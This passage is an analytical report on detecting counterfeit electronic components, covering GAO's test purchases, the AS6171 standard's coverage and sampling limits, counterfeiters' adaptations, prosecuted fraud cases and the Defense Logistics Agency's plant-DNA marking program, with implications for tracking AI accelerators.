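| Solderability | 0 | 1 |

Some of the fakes were crude. A memory chip of a type used in at least 41 weapons systems contained a competitor's die with a different part number. The label on a signal-switching chip covered the remains of another manufacturer's name. But a memory chip of the same type, bought separately, passed inspection when the laboratory opened it. The evidence was on its exterior, where someone had ground down the surface and refurbished the pins, leaving them thinner than the specification allowed.

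The manufacturers' records were as useful as some of the instruments. For several parts, the maker confirmed that the final round of orders had begun in 2001 or that the last shipment was in 2003, so the later dates on the chips had to be false.

The sample was not representative, as GAO warned. The Senate committee chose the part numbers, GAO chose among the cheapest offers, and all 16 parts came from China. The results are also limited evidence of how well the tests work. The laboratory used the same tests to decide that the seven obsolete parts were counterfeit, so the tests' good results on those parts are unsurprising. The five parts with impossible dates are better evidence because GAO knew from the start that their labels had to be false. Visual inspection and electron microscopy each found problems with all five. But GAO included no genuine parts, so the results don't show how often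 the laboratory would have rejected one.

### How many chips to test

A laboratory runs some tests on only a sample of the chips. For a lot of more than 200 chips, the sampling plan in CALCE's briefing calls for a general visual check of all the chips, a detailed visual check of 119, electrical tests of 116 and X-ray images of 45. The fluorescence, solvent and package-opening tests need only three chips each, and the laboratory can use the same chips for more than one destructive test. The plan allows no failures in any of these samples.

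A simple formula shows what sampling can achieve. Let p be the share of counterfeits in the lot, s the chance that the tests recognize a counterfeit when they meet one, and n the number of chips tested. One randomly chosen chip has a chance of ps of being both counterfeit and recognized. The chance of catching at least one counterfeit in the sample is therefore

1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ

Suppose 5 percent of a large lot is counterfeit and the laboratory tests 60 chips. If the tests detect every counterfeit they are used on, the chance of catching at least one is about 95 percent. If they detect only 65 percent of counterfeits, the chance falls to about 86 percent. This calculation slightly understates the chance for small lots. If eight of the radar contractor's 160 memory chips were counterfeit, perfect tests on 60 chips would catch at least one about 98 percent of the time.

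Tests that use only three chips are much more likely to miss counterfeits. If 5 percent of the lot has the wrong die and only opening the package would reveal it, opening three chips gives a 14 percent chance of finding a counterfeit. A 95 percent chance would require destroying 59 chips. Three are plenty when the entire lot is counterfeit, but a seller who mixes a few counterfeits into a genuine lot will usually get them past this test.

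The standard's coverage score is an average over a list of defects, while s is the chance of recognizing a whole counterfeit chip, which may have many defects or none. The score therefore can't be used as s, and the 65 percent in the example is an assumption that happens to equal the moderate tier's coverage target. A chip that someone has sanded, coated and fitted with new pins has several defects for the laboratory to find, so s could be well above the coverage score. For a chip straight from the original production line, s could be close to zero. GAO's results show how much the two measures can differ. In the low-risk example, fluorescence of the pins adds less than 2 points of coverage and the X-ray image adds 10, yet four of GAO's seven obsolete parts failed fluorescence and only two failed the X-ray.

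The formula also assumes that the tests' mistakes are independent. Counterfeits from one workshop tend to be alike, so a test that misses the first will probably miss the rest. If the tests always catch 65 percent of counterfeiters' methods and never catch the other 35 percent, the chance of detection with a sample of 60 chips is about 62 percent rather than 86. A larger sample can't raise it above 65 percent.

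To measure s, someone would have to send laboratories a blind mix of genuine chips and counterfeits of varying type and quality, then compare the laboratories' verdicts. In 2022 Azarian still listed "unbiased data on effectiveness of tests" among the field's needs. Without such data, a buyer has to guess s, the number that matters most, even though they can calculate the sample size precisely.

Finally, the sample has to be random. A defense buyer can take chips from the box at random, but a regulator auditing AI accelerators would have to prevent the holder from choosing which ones to present.

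### Overproduced and tampered parts

AS6171/1 also has a score for each type of counterfeit. In CALCE's low-risk example, coverage is about 53 percent for recycled parts and 52 percent for remarked parts, but under 5 percent for cloned parts and 1.4 percent for overproduced parts.

More tests would do little to improve the last figure. An overproduced chip comes off the same line as the authorized ones, so it has no physical trace of its origin. A laboratory might catch one if the factory skipped the final tests and the chip happened to be defective. Otherwise the evidence is in the factory's production records and the manufacturer's list of serial numbers, if there is one. This is a serious gap for AI accelerators, since a regulator would want to know about chips that never entered the registry. Azarian reported in 2022 that the committee planned to drop the score by type from the standard,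 which would take away the figure that shows buyers this weakness most clearly.

AS6171/1 does not address tampered parts. Its score is an average over 69 known defects of ordinary counterfeits, and a chip with a hidden malicious change may show none of them and so score perfectly. Azarian's examples of such tampering include slightly thinner internal connections and small changes in the chemical treatment of the silicon. The saboteur will also have made sure that the chip passes the manufacturer's usual tests.

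To address this gap, the committee has proposed ten new kinds of defect for tampered parts, including unexpected radio emissions and altered circuits. It has also drafted a method called netlist assurance, in which analysts recover the circuit diagram from the physical chip and search it for behavior that should not be there. According to Das (2026), in *CALCE/SMTA Counterfeit Symposium in its Twentieth Year*, this draft had passed a ballot without any disapprovals by April 2026, and several other new and revised test methods were waiting to be released together. The free software for calculating coverage is also due for an update that will add tampered parts and about double the number of test methods, according to Azarian's June 2026 *An Introduction to the SAE Online Tool for AS6171 Test Set Selection*.

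### Comparing with a known-good part

Many of these tests work much better if the laboratory has a chip it knows to be genuine, often called a golden sample, because it can then compare labels, X-ray images, materials and electrical behavior directly. Without one, it can check the data sheet, but data sheets seldom show the exact typeface of the label or the layout of the internal wires. It can also check whether the chips in the lot match one another. That worked well for GAO's purchases, many of which contained a mix of different dies, but it would not work against a counterfeiter who relabels 500 identical chips in the same way. In *Predict the Risk. Prove the Part. A Unified Counterfeit Mitigation Strategy*, Nguyen calls the combination of golden samples and better data "transformative", though his company has an interest in the approach.

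The golden sample has to come from the same period as the chip being inspected, because manufacturers change their products. CALCE counted the change notices that Altera, a maker of programmable chips, issued from 1996 to 2014. There were 37 for new or different assembly and test sites, 35 for new or different chip factories, 27 for new or revised dies and 17 for changes in markings or date codes. In 2008 Altera replaced one plastic packaging compound with another that absorbed about twice as much water and contained five times as much chloride. A laboratory that compared genuine chips from before and after this change could find different materials and wrongly suspect a counterfeit. For a chip that went out of production decades ago, a golden sample from the right period may be as hard to find as the chip itself.

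A golden sample shows what a chip model should look like, but it does not distinguish one genuine chip from another. A registry of AI accelerators would also need to tell individual chips apart, so it would have to rely on an identity specific to each one.

### Automated inspection

Much of the standard still depends on inspectors using microscopes. Pai and Zheng, in *Objective Visual Inspection Measurement Result in Counterfeit IC Detection Using Artificial Intelligence*, argue that results are inconsistent because inspectors judge texture and sanding marks by eye. Their employer, the testing company Global ETS, has built software that scores surface texture, compares the typefaces on labels, and marks suspicious areas for an inspector to check. The company trained it on its own library of authentic and counterfeit chips. Consistent scores would make audits easier, even if the software were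 no more accurate than a good inspector.

Accuracy is still a problem. AutoDetect, one of the earlier systems reviewed in *FedEDAuth* (2026), learns from microscope images what authentic chips look like and flags chips whose images it cannot reproduce well. It was 83 percent accurate. If that rate applied equally to authentic and counterfeit chips, a lot of 1,000 with 50 counterfeits would produce about 42 correct alarms and 160 false ones. This might be good enough to decide which chips a laboratory examines first, but not to reject the whole lot.

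Software can also examine far more parts than people can. *Secure Hardware Assurance Using Visual AI and Deep Learning on AOI Imaging* (2025) proposes using software to analyze the pictures that automatic inspection cameras take of assembled circuit boards. A factory could then check every component instead of a sample, although the pictures show only the outside.

That limitation is significant because a part's exterior reveals less than it used to. In June 2026 the director of the laboratory that tested GAO's parts told an industry symposium that even advanced visual inspection was no longer sufficient. In *Advanced Detection Techniques for Counterfeit Electronic Components*, Williams attributes this to counterfeiters' access to chip fabrication and says large defense companies increasingly demand the high- and critical-tier tests for parts they cannot trace. SMT sells those tests, but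 the argument fits the coverage figures, which are very low for cloned parts when a laboratory relies mainly on surface inspection and X-rays.

Other researchers are trying to make electrical screening quick enough for large numbers of chips. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) notes that electrical measurements can be faster than detailed imaging and leave the chip intact. One approach, power spectrum analysis, records how a chip's pins respond to signals of different frequencies. In an October 2025 presentation, a University of Maryland doctoral student compared a commercial system for this with ordinary bench equipment (CALCE, 2025). The US standards institute NIST is working on a related system that sends radio signals into a chip and uses AI to classify the reflections. Its aims are low cost, rapid deployment and a high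 interception rate (Chuang, Lai and Griffith, 2025, *Counterfeit IC Detection Using RF Excited Signals and AI-assisted Classification*).

Some electrical methods may not need a golden sample. *FedEDAuth* describes a test for recycled chips in which the tester briefly ages a chip, checks which bits go wrong and uses the pattern to estimate how long the chip has been in use. Another method compares signal paths that slow with age against paths that hardly change. Both detect wear, which a counterfeiter cannot remove by sanding the chip, but they cannot identify unused clones or overproduced chips, which have no wear.

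## How counterfeiters adapted to inspection

Laboratories added several of the tests in AS6171 because counterfeiters had found ways past simpler ones. Much of the dated evidence for this comes from SMT Corp., the company that tested GAO's purchases. SMT sells inspection services and hard-to-find parts, so it gains when buyers believe counterfeits are improving. Its dates also show only when it announced each new counterfeiting technique, which counterfeiters may already have been using for some time.

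### From smeared logos to clean surfaces

Early relabeling was often careless. Das shows examples from the first years of the University of Maryland's symposium on counterfeit parts, which began in 2007. One chip has a smeared logo. Another, sold as a Motorola microcontroller, has the wrong part number and no country-of-origin marking.

Some customers knew they were buying counterfeits. In his Senate testimony, *Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the U.S. Military Supply Chain*, Sharpe (2011) described a trip he made to China in July 2008 as an executive of SMT. In Shantou he saw used chips being washed in a river and dried on the bank. In nearby Shenzhen he heard that local manufacturers and brokers knowingly bought counterfeits at 70 percent below the price of authentic chips, even though up to 15 percent might not work. Foreign brokers were told that the chips were new, and some of their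 customers checked whether this was true.

Inspectors usually wiped the chip with acetone to remove any false coating. In August 2009 SMT reported a coating that acetone did not affect. In *Acetone to test for blacktopping doesn't always work in counterfeit detection*, Hammond, a distributor who used to chair the committee for the AS6081 standard, says counterfeiters changed their materials after working out that inspectors relied on acetone. Inspectors responded by scraping the surface with a blade or using stronger, heated solvents such as Dynasolve.

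The stronger solvents also damage genuine parts. Shacka (2013), in *Evaluation of Solvent Resistance Tests*, tried four solvent tests on nine types of part that NASA had kept since buying them and believed to be authentic. Neither acetone nor a mixture of mineral spirits and alcohol affected any of them. Dynasolve removed markings from seven types, lifted packaging material from six of these, and partly dissolved the seventh, a resistor. Another heated solvent cracked the same type of resistor when it was left in the liquid a few minutes too long. The main test used only one part of each type per solvent, too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. Still, an inspector who does not know how the genuine part reacts could easily reject it.

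In June 2011, SMT reported a way to remove a chip's markings that required no new coating. Because such a chip has no added coating for solvents to dissolve, an inspector has to look for changes in surface texture, for instance with a scanning electron microscope. That November, SMT reported that counterfeiters could also recondition the tops of ceramic packages, which are common on military-grade chips.

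Standards were slower than laboratories to adopt new detection methods. GAO's laboratory was using both the solvent Dynasolve and electron microscopy by 2012. SAE International's *Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by External Visual Inspection* (2017), the part of AS6171 that covers resurfacing and surface texture, first came out in October 2016. According to a symposium notice from CALCE (2022), the next revision of IDEA-STD-1010, the independent distributors' inspection standard, would cover heated solvents and electron microscopy for the first time. The AS6171 update pending in April 2026 adds laser scanning microscopy. A buyer who orders only the tests in a published standard may therefore be checking for counterfeiting methods from several years earlier.

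### Substituted dies and clones

A counterfeiter who starts with a new package has no old label to remove. The industry database ERAI has described two suspect parts of this kind. *Do Cloned Parts Exist in the Market?*, by Snider and Heinichen, discusses a programmable chip sold under the Altera name. *How to Spot a Counterfeit*, by Akhoundov, describes 50 amplifier chips sold under the Analog Devices name.

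| Test | "Altera" chip (2018) | "Analog Devices" chip (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | Markings differed from a genuine chip's | Nothing suspicious |
| Solvents and scraping | Nothing suspicious | Nothing suspicious |
| Scanning electron microscopy | Nothing suspicious | Not reported |
| X-ray fluorescence of the pins | Wrong metals | Not reported |
| X-ray image | Wrong die size and internal wiring | Nothing suspicious |
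| Opening the package | Die layout differed from a genuine chip's | Die had an unknown logo |
| Electrical test | Passed a check that its memory was blank | All 49 tested chips failed |

The amplifiers looked genuine, but the die inside each one could not do the job, so a laboratory that ran only the surface tests would have passed all 50. Their makers evidently expected buyers to look at the chips without powering them on.

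Clones are harder to catch because they work. SMT says it found the first fully functional ones in 2012. *Clones*, a 2014 conference talk by Sharpe, warned that they could pass both visual inspection and electrical tests against the manufacturer's data sheet. Sharpe's *The Progression of the Counterfeit and Clone Integrated Circuit Threat* describes later clones of microcontrollers and of the small memory chips that load a program into a programmable chip. Other equipment checks these devices for an identification code before it will work with them, and the clones return the correct code. Every genuine chip of a given model has the same code, so a counterfeiter has to copy it only once. A registry of AI accelerators needs a different identity for each chip, but even these identities would fail if somebody could read them out and copy them.

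People in the industry disagree about how many of these parts are clones. Some ERAI members told Snider and Heinichen that copying a chip would take too much time and money. Others pointed out that manufacturers disclose so little about product changes that outsiders cannot be sure an unfamiliar die is a copy.

McHale (2015), in *Threat of counterfeit parts to defense supply chain getting worse*, asked four people from the industry about cloned chips. Lee Mathiesen of Lansdale Semiconductor, an authorized aftermarket maker, wondered who could afford to design and make clones, and suggested that a government might be paying. Leon Hamiter, a consultant, explained some clones as genuine dies in new packages. The dies could come from scrapped boards, stolen masks (the stencils for printing a circuit on a wafer), or extra wafers at a foundry. Chips made from extra wafers would be overproduced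 parts rather than clones.

The devices that SMT names suggest another answer to Mathiesen. Microcontrollers and configuration memories are ordinary parts that sell in large numbers, so a cloner can spread the cost of the design over many sales. Dan Deisz of Rochester Electronics, another aftermarket maker, told McHale that clones tend to work at room temperature but fail in extreme heat or cold. If so, electrical tests across the full temperature range should catch many clones that pass at room temperature.

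### Changing the paperwork

A seller can also leave the chip as it is and change the information the buyer gets about it. VisionTech Components, a Florida broker, sold hundreds of thousands of counterfeit chips to the Navy, defense contractors and others, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Administrator of VisionTech Components, LLC Sentenced To 38 Months in Prison* (2011). The department noted in a court filing that the company had a standard certificate of conformance but no engineer or other quality expert. When customers complained that their chips had failed tests, VisionTech offered replacements or refunds, and it paid out more than $1 million in refunds from 2007 to 2009. Inspection did the company fairly little harm, because customers who didn't test their chips kept them.

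Rogelio Vasquez, who ran a California broker called PRB Logics, had test results edited. The U.S. Department of Justice's *O.C. Businessman Sentenced to 46 Months in Prison* describes how he bought old chips from China between 2009 and 2016 and sold them as new. He had a Chinese laboratory write two versions of its report, an accurate one and one that left out the visual inspection and marking tests that would have exposed the chips. Some of his chips ended up in a classified Air Force weapon system. He later sold eight more to an undercover agent, believing they were for the B-1 bomber.

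According to Snider, in *Evaluating Risk*, Vasquez also put the edited reports in shipments as evidence that the chips were genuine, so that customs officers would not seize the chips. Buyers did have other warnings. ERAI's *Independent Distributor Pleads Guilty to Supplying Counterfeits to US Military* says the database had already reported PRB Logics three times. AS6171 now requires a laboratory to list the defects that its tests did not cover, which would make missing marking tests easier to notice if the laboratory is honest. The laboratory in this case was working with the seller.

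Sellers can also forge traceability records. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Man Sentenced for Selling $3.5M in Counterfeit and Substandard Electronics* describes how Steve Kim sold cooling-fan assemblies to the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA), which buys most of the military's spare parts. Some of the fans were counterfeit, and others were used or surplus stock that he described as new. When the agency asked where they came from, Kim gave it tracing documents that he had made himself, often signed with a false name. A regulator of AI accelerators could be deceived in the same way if it relied on a holder's own account of where its chips had been.

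### Why surface tests lose value first

Sharpe explains this history by saying that published tests teach counterfeiters what to fix. He told McHale that they had improved "seemingly overnight" each time a new detection method became public. He offers no direct evidence that they follow the inspection literature, and a workshop might choose a tougher coating just because it lasts longer. The Vasquez case is better evidence that sellers know which tests matter, because Vasquez had the laboratory remove the results that would have exposed him. Sellers can also learn what to change without reading standards, from a customer who rejects a batch and explains why.

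Counterfeiters are most likely to learn to pass cheap surface tests. Nearly every careful buyer uses these tests, so a chip that passes them can be sold almost anywhere. They also need little equipment, so a seller can try them on its own chips first. And the counterfeiter has to improve only the outside of the chip, whereas an internal inspection requires the right die and a full electrical test requires a die that performs like the original. The manufacturer's confidential records are harder still to prepare for, because the seller cannot check a label against them before shipping.

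Costs also favor the counterfeiter, at least for surface work. NTS's *Counterfeit Component Testing, Inspection & Certification Programs*, a testing company's sales page, puts the cost of screening a typical lot of fewer than 200 parts at $800 to $2,000, depending on whether the flaw is visible or the laboratory has to destroy chips to find it. For a lot of almost 200, this is about $4 to $10 per chip. The counterfeiter's costs are less certain, but the 70 percent discount in Shenzhen gives a rough upper limit. If a workshop can profitably sell a fake of a $100 chip for $30, the scrap, labor and coating together cost less than $30. More importantly, a workshop develops a better coating only once, while buyers pay for the stronger test on every lot.

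The price of the chip determines whether testing is worthwhile. Vasquez admitted to trafficking more than 9,000 chips valued at $894,218, or about $99 each. Testing 200 such chips would add 4 to 10 percent to their price. For $1 chips, the same tests would cost several times as much as the lot, so few buyers will pay for testing unless a failure would be dangerous.

Clones reverse part of this calculation because the counterfeiter has to pay for a design and a production run before selling anything. Tests that force counterfeiters to make new silicon are therefore useful even if some clones get through, because they exclude counterfeiters who have only a sander and a supply of scrap.

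Sharpe told McHale in 2015 that the best answer to counterfeits was to use authorized suppliers wherever possible. But he wanted the methods for detecting clones kept secret. He said that clones had already gotten past AS6171, which SAE had not yet released, and that catching them would take closely guarded technology such as Barricade, a detection system from the research organization Battelle. The low coverage of cloned parts in CALCE's later example supports his view of AS6171. Secrecy, however, makes it hard for buyers to compare laboratories and for a contractor to show the government that a test was adequate. A better test would depend on something counterfeiters cannot copy, so that they could read about it and still not pass.

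### Crude counterfeits are still common

These adaptations don't mean that most counterfeits are sophisticated. Nearly all of Vasquez's scheme took place after SMT reported the acetone-proof coating, yet Snider says Vasquez's chips failed acetone tests. Editing a report was apparently easier than finding a better coating. Sharpe expected counterfeiters to keep producing large quantities of crudely refurbished parts as long as people bought them.

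Recent laboratory data fit this view. *Quality Inspection Report for Electronic Components* (Read, 2026) describes more than 18,000 test operations that White Horse Laboratories carried out in May 2026. Visual inspection was the service customers requested most and one of four methods that found many of the failures, along with X-rays, opening the package and functional tests. But crude counterfeits will be overrepresented in any such figures because they are the easiest to recognize.

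Older tests are still worth running because many suspect counterfeits pass electrical tests. Akhoundov found in ERAI's data for 2025 that 24 percent of the suspect counterfeits reported that year had passed electrical testing, 12 percent had failed, and the rest had no reported result. Two-thirds of those with a known result had therefore passed, and the true share may be higher because people who report parts often leave out tests that found no problem. Since recycled chips often still work, the best evidence against one may be a scratched surface or a label that comes off. A laboratory that replaced visual inspection with electrical tests would catch more bad dies but miss more recycled chips.

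Counterfeiters put effort into ordinary parts as well as valuable ones. Programmable chips, some of which are very expensive, were the most frequently reported type in 2025, at more than 15 percent of the total, but the convincing amplifiers from 2020 and the microcontrollers that SMT found cloned were ordinary parts. A part's total sales probably matter more than its price. Counterfeiters are also trying new brands. Of the brands reported in 2025, 23 percent had never appeared in the database before. One of them, the connector maker Omnetics, learned that distributors in China were offering more of its product than it had ever made, which it could tell from its own production figures without inspecting any connectors.

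AI accelerators may be an exception because they are so hard to make. Reports to ERAI fell in 2025 while chip sales rose by about a quarter. Akhoundov suggests this is partly because much of the growth came from high-end AI parts, whose complexity and regulation make them harder to counterfeit. That explanation is a guess, and it applies mainly to copies of the chip itself. A seller could still put a false label on a card that carries a cheaper or broken chip. Das's examples of current counterfeiting include an entire network card, and the pending update to AS6171 has a new section on testing assemblies.

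## Marking chips with botanical DNA

The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) chose ink containing plant DNA because it wanted a mark that counterfeiters could not copy even if they had read about it. From November 2012, DLA required this ink on the microcircuits it bought, and the only approved source was Applied DNA Sciences of Stony Brook, New York. Most chip manufacturers refused to use the ink, and two years later DLA took over the marking itself.

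### From plant to laboratory

The company cuts a strand of plant DNA into segments and joins them in a new order, according to Electronics360's *DNA Marking for Fighting the Fakes* (2014). It then mixes a very small amount of this DNA and a material that glows under ultraviolet light into ink or a clear coating. A chip supplier can print the ordinary label with the ink or add a separate, invisible mark to the package.

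An inspector first checks for the glow with a handheld detector. Applied DNA Sciences' *New Technology, Based on Plant DNA, Thwarts Counterfeit Parts* (2013) describes two colors, red for a mark that the manufacturer applied and yellow for one that a distributor applied. This check is quick, but it shows only that the chip has the right kind of ink. To identify the mark, the inspector swabs it and sends the swab to a laboratory. The laboratory uses the polymerase chain reaction (PCR) to copy one stretch of the DNA billions of times, then sorts the copies by length and compares the result with Applied DNA Sciences' records.

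PCR needs primers, which are short strands of DNA that match the ends of the stretch to be copied. Applied DNA Sciences' *DNA Marking and Authentication* presents this requirement as the main protection, because someone who doesn't know the sequence can't make the primers and so can't pick out the stretch that matters. The company keeps the sequences encrypted and gives each person access to only part of them. An imitator would need DNA with the right sequence to fool the laboratory, but only ink that glows the right color to fool the handheld detector.

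However, a forger may not need to know the sequence. In *Hybridization-encoded DNA tags with paper-based readout for anti-forgery raw material tracking* (2025), Li, Crown and colleagues forged several existing kinds of DNA tag with a simple laboratory procedure. They also point out that a forger can defeat any DNA tag by moving material from a genuine item to a fake one, for instance with a swab. Applied DNA Sciences maintains that a transferred mark loses its structure and fails authentication. But the company's own laboratory test works on DNA that a swab has lifted off a chip, so at least some of the DNA survives the transfer. In *POSERS* (2025), Tafazoli Yazdi, Nejjar and Hochrein argue that tags with fixed sequences become more vulnerable to copying as equipment for reading and making DNA improves. Both groups were proposing their own tags, so they had a reason to stress the faults of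 older ones.

The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) tested the mark before requiring it. *DLA, industry fight counterfeits with DNA technology* (Reece, 2012) describes the first trial, in which the chipmaker Altera marked chips on its production line and sent them to an independent distributor. DLA (2012) reported that this trial covered about 20,000 chips and that the laboratory distinguished marked from unmarked chips in blind samples without a mistake. A second trial, at a large factory abroad, covered about 385,000 chips.

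The research organization Battelle then tried to defeat the mark. It received information about the technology, a year to prepare and 500 marked chips. It altered the marks on some of the chips and returned all 500, and Applied DNA Sciences correctly identified which marks had been altered. This is good evidence that damage to a mark is detectable, but weaker evidence about forgery, because Applied DNA Sciences read the marks itself and all the chips had started out with a genuine mark.

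### The mandate

The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) announced its DNA marking requirement in August 2012, effective November 15. The requirement covered Federal Supply Class (FSC) 5962, the government's category for microcircuits. DLA's *DNA Authentication Marking on Items in FSC 5962* (2012) required each contractor to use DNA unique to that contractor and to keep records proving it. The rule applied only to chips sold directly to DLA, so defense contractors that bought chips for their own products didn't need marked ones.

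The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) had practical reasons for wanting a mark. Its officials said it could not simply buy obsolete chips from manufacturers, because its orders were too small to make new production worthwhile. Investigators also often could not find out who had sold a bad chip once a mechanic had taken it out of its packaging and installed it or put it in a storage bin. A mark on the chip would solve this problem even if it never exposed a counterfeit directly. DLA's *Frequently Asked Questions for DNA Marking* (2014) describes the mark as one of several tools, alongside testing, careful choice of suppliers and software that looks for odd purchases.

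Manufacturers thought DLA was making them pay for a problem they had not caused. The Semiconductor Industry Association told DLA that the plan would force them to change approved production processes in billion-dollar factories, according to *Pentagon stirs up semiconductor industry with its requirement to mark parts* (Keller, 2012). JEDEC, which writes standards for the chip industry, asked who would be liable, what DLA would do about older chips, and whether the ink met military requirements for permanence, conductivity and fungus resistance. Both organizations asked for a delay, and DLA refused.

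In January 2013 DLA officials met a JEDEC group that included representatives of 21 manufacturers. Nineteen were not pursuing DNA marking, and 13 of these said they never would. The officials said DLA spent about $12 million a year on these microcircuits, buying from more than 200 sellers. A chipmaker could easily decide that marking chips for such a small customer was not worth the trouble.

### What a mark would cost

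In Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Guest viewpoint* (2013), Lee Mathiesen calculated the cost of a typical order. Mathiesen worked for Lansdale Semiconductor, the aftermarket maker, and chaired a JEDEC subcommittee. DLA's average order was for fewer than 20 chips. Mathiesen assumed that adding the mark counted as relabeling under the military specification, which would require retesting the lot and destroying 33 extra chips.

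| Cost | Without the mark | With the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at $50 each | $1,000 for 20 | $2,650 for 53 |
| Marking | None | $500 |
| Retesting | None | $5,000 |
| Total | $1,000 | $8,150 |
| Per delivered chip | $50 | $407.50 |

The table leaves out $12,000 for auditing a marking company and changing the manufacturer's quality plan. It also leaves out $68,000 for ink and other initial costs, which DLA had agreed to pay.

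DLA disagreed about the retesting. It said that an additional mark was not in itself relabeling, and that a manufacturer might need only to check that the mark withstood solvents. Once a manufacturer had approved an outside company to do the marking, it would not have to repeat the tests for every order. If DLA was right, most of the extra $7,150 would be unnecessary. But a manufacturer that followed DLA's reading could, if that reading was wrong, have sold chips that no longer met their military specification, a large risk for a $1,000 order.

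Even if DLA's reading is right, the startup cost was a problem. Security Magazine's *Enterprises, Government Agencies Face Counterfeiting Threats* reports that 17 companies were marking chips by August 2013. At $68,000 each, their startup costs would total about $1.2 million, a tenth of what DLA spent on these chips in a year. Equipping all 200 sellers would have cost more than DLA's annual spending on the chips. DLA expected prices to fall as more companies took part.

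Mathiesen also raised the question of warranties. Manufacturers do not honor them on chips bought from independent distributors, and a JEDEC standard forbids selling a chip as new after extra processing. A distributor that added DNA to a genuine chip would therefore be selling an altered product under the manufacturer's name, and Mathiesen asked whether this might itself count as trafficking in counterfeits. Under the definition in the defense purchasing rules, it probably would not if the distributor disclosed the mark, but the manufacturer's chip would still be on the market without its backing.

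The manufacturers' most serious objection was that the rule would push DLA toward riskier sellers. If they and their authorized distributors stopped bidding, DLA would have to buy from brokers. Dan Deisz of Rochester Electronics later said that this had happened. In *DNA marking of ICs still causing discontent* (McHale, 2015), he says that authorized suppliers had provided 80 percent of DLA's purchases in this class, that brokers came to provide 80 percent, and that DLA's costs doubled over the six quarters after the mandate. Rochester competes with brokers for these sales, and Deisz did not give a source for the figures. However, DLA's own reasons for changing the program suggest that cost and a shortage of willing suppliers were real problems.

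### DLA takes over the marking

On December 15, 2014, DLA stopped requiring suppliers to mark their chips and began marking them at its electronics laboratory in Columbus, Ohio. DLA said this would lower the cost of the program and bring in as many suppliers as possible, according to Circuits Assembly. Marking by suppliers had also delayed deliveries. DLA stopped reimbursing new licenses. To compete, a supplier now had to either provide documents tracing its chips to the original manufacturer or be on DLA's list of approved distributors that test what they sell.

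Mathiesen had mentioned the same idea in 2013 as a way to save millions of dollars a year, and said DLA's director had rejected it. After the change, Mathiesen agreed that chips had become cheaper and arrived sooner, but still saw no point in marking those from authorized sources. To mark a chip, DLA had to take it out of its protective packaging, which created another chance to damage it.

The laboratory expected to mark about 85,000 chips a year. Jones (2016), in *DNA marking technology improves quality through fraud prevention*, reports that the laboratory had marked more than 120,000 by September 2016, or roughly 67,000 a year. Jones also reports more than 700,000 marked chips in circulation, but more than half of those would have come from the two early trials.

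It is less clear how much a mark reveals. The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) said when the laboratory opened that a swab test could lead to the supplier, part number, lot and contract. Mathiesen said in 2015 that DLA put the same DNA on every chip, wherever it came from, and asked how that made the chips traceable. A later DLA contract notice, *CL20203002 DNA Markings* (2021), called for at least four marks a year. If each mark is a separate DNA sequence, four are far too few to give every supplier and lot its own. The DNA would then show only that a chip had passed through DLA's laboratory during a certain period, and DLA would have to find the other details in its purchasing records.

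### Who supplied it and who made it

Suppose DLA needs 50 memory chips that are out of production. A broker on its list of testing distributors has 50 without papers. They are commercial chips that somebody has carefully relabeled as military ones, and their dies come from the right manufacturer. The broker tests the chips, but not at very low temperatures, and finds nothing wrong. DLA inspects the chips, accepts them and marks them with DNA.

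Two years later, one of the chips fails in an aircraft in cold weather. A technician swabs it, and if DLA's records are good, they lead to the broker and the other 49 chips. This is valuable, and more than L-3 could do when it tried to work out which military systems contained its suspect parts. But for two years the counterfeits had the same mark as DLA's genuine chips, so anyone who took the mark as proof of authenticity would have trusted them more.

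Officials at the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) knew about this limit. Chris Metz, who ran the program, said in 2012 that marking at the distributor would establish provenance "from that point forward." That October, DLA's *RFI for DNA Marking Technologies* (2012) described DNA marks as a proven way to show authenticity when the original manufacturer applied them. The Altera trial had tested manufacturer-applied marks. Since 2014, DLA's laboratory has marked chips itself after checking their documents and inspecting them, according to GAO. Its marks can therefore be no more reliable than those checks.

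A factory mark can show who made a chip, and it makes some counterfeiting harder because sanding the package removes the mark and a new coating hides it. But a missing mark is suspicious only if the manufacturer marks every chip of that type. Altera's older chips had no DNA, so a buyer could not reject an Altera chip just because it was unmarked. A factory mark also stays on a recycled chip resold under its original label, so it would not reveal the earlier use.

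DLA was too small a customer to get whole product lines marked. A law could require this for AI accelerators, and an unmarked one would then be suspicious wherever it turned up. The mark would still identify only a manufacturer or a batch, not the individual chip.

Mathiesen's position was closer to DLA's than the dispute suggests. He wanted DLA to buy from manufacturers and authorized distributors whenever it could, without requiring DNA marking. For the remaining purchases, which he put at 5 percent of the counterfeit problem, he supported marking chips from independent distributors so that DLA could trace a bad chip to its seller. DLA instead marks all its microcircuits. This is simpler to run, but if authorized suppliers provide most of the chips, most of the effort goes to chips that already have good documentation.

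### Counterfeits found

Neither DLA nor GAO appears to have published a count of counterfeits found by reading the DNA mark. DLA's figures cover chips marked and swabs successfully read. The closest figure comes from Applied DNA Sciences, which announced in September 2013 that the program had stopped counterfeits in three incidents. The company did not name the parts or the sellers, or say whether the DNA or some other check had exposed the counterfeits.

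A low count would not prove that the program failed. Since 2014 DLA has marked chips only after accepting them, so the mark can directly expose only a chip that someone swaps in later, such as at a repair depot. It may also discourage sellers who know that DLA can trace a bad chip to them. Judging the program fairly would require knowing how often investigators swabbed a failed chip and whether the result led them to a supplier they could not have found otherwise, but DLA has not released those figures either. Applied DNA Sciences itself warned that a marking system becomes "no more than a label claim" unless distributors and users check regularly.

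### A replacement for the only supplier

In 2012 the chip industry worried about relying on one company, Applied DNA Sciences. DLA answered in 2014 that the company had proved stable and that there were contingency plans. But in February 2025 the company announced in *Applied DNA Reports First Quarter Fiscal 2025 Financial Results* that it was leaving the DNA tagging business, although it would continue to service some existing contracts. It later renamed itself BNB Plus and turned to holding cryptocurrency, according to *Applied DNA Rebrands as BNB Plus Corp*.

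On April 21, 2026, DLA asked other companies for information about technologies that could match or improve on the DNA mark. It did not give a reason, but its 2021 contract for the ink could last at most five years and its supplier was leaving the market. The Defense Logistics Agency's *RFI* (2026) calls for a durable mark that does not damage the chip and a process that can handle up to 10,000 chips in seven days. The main requirement is to trace a chip to its "original vendor" after someone has removed it from its packaging. The term still means the company that sold the chip to DLA, which may not have made it.

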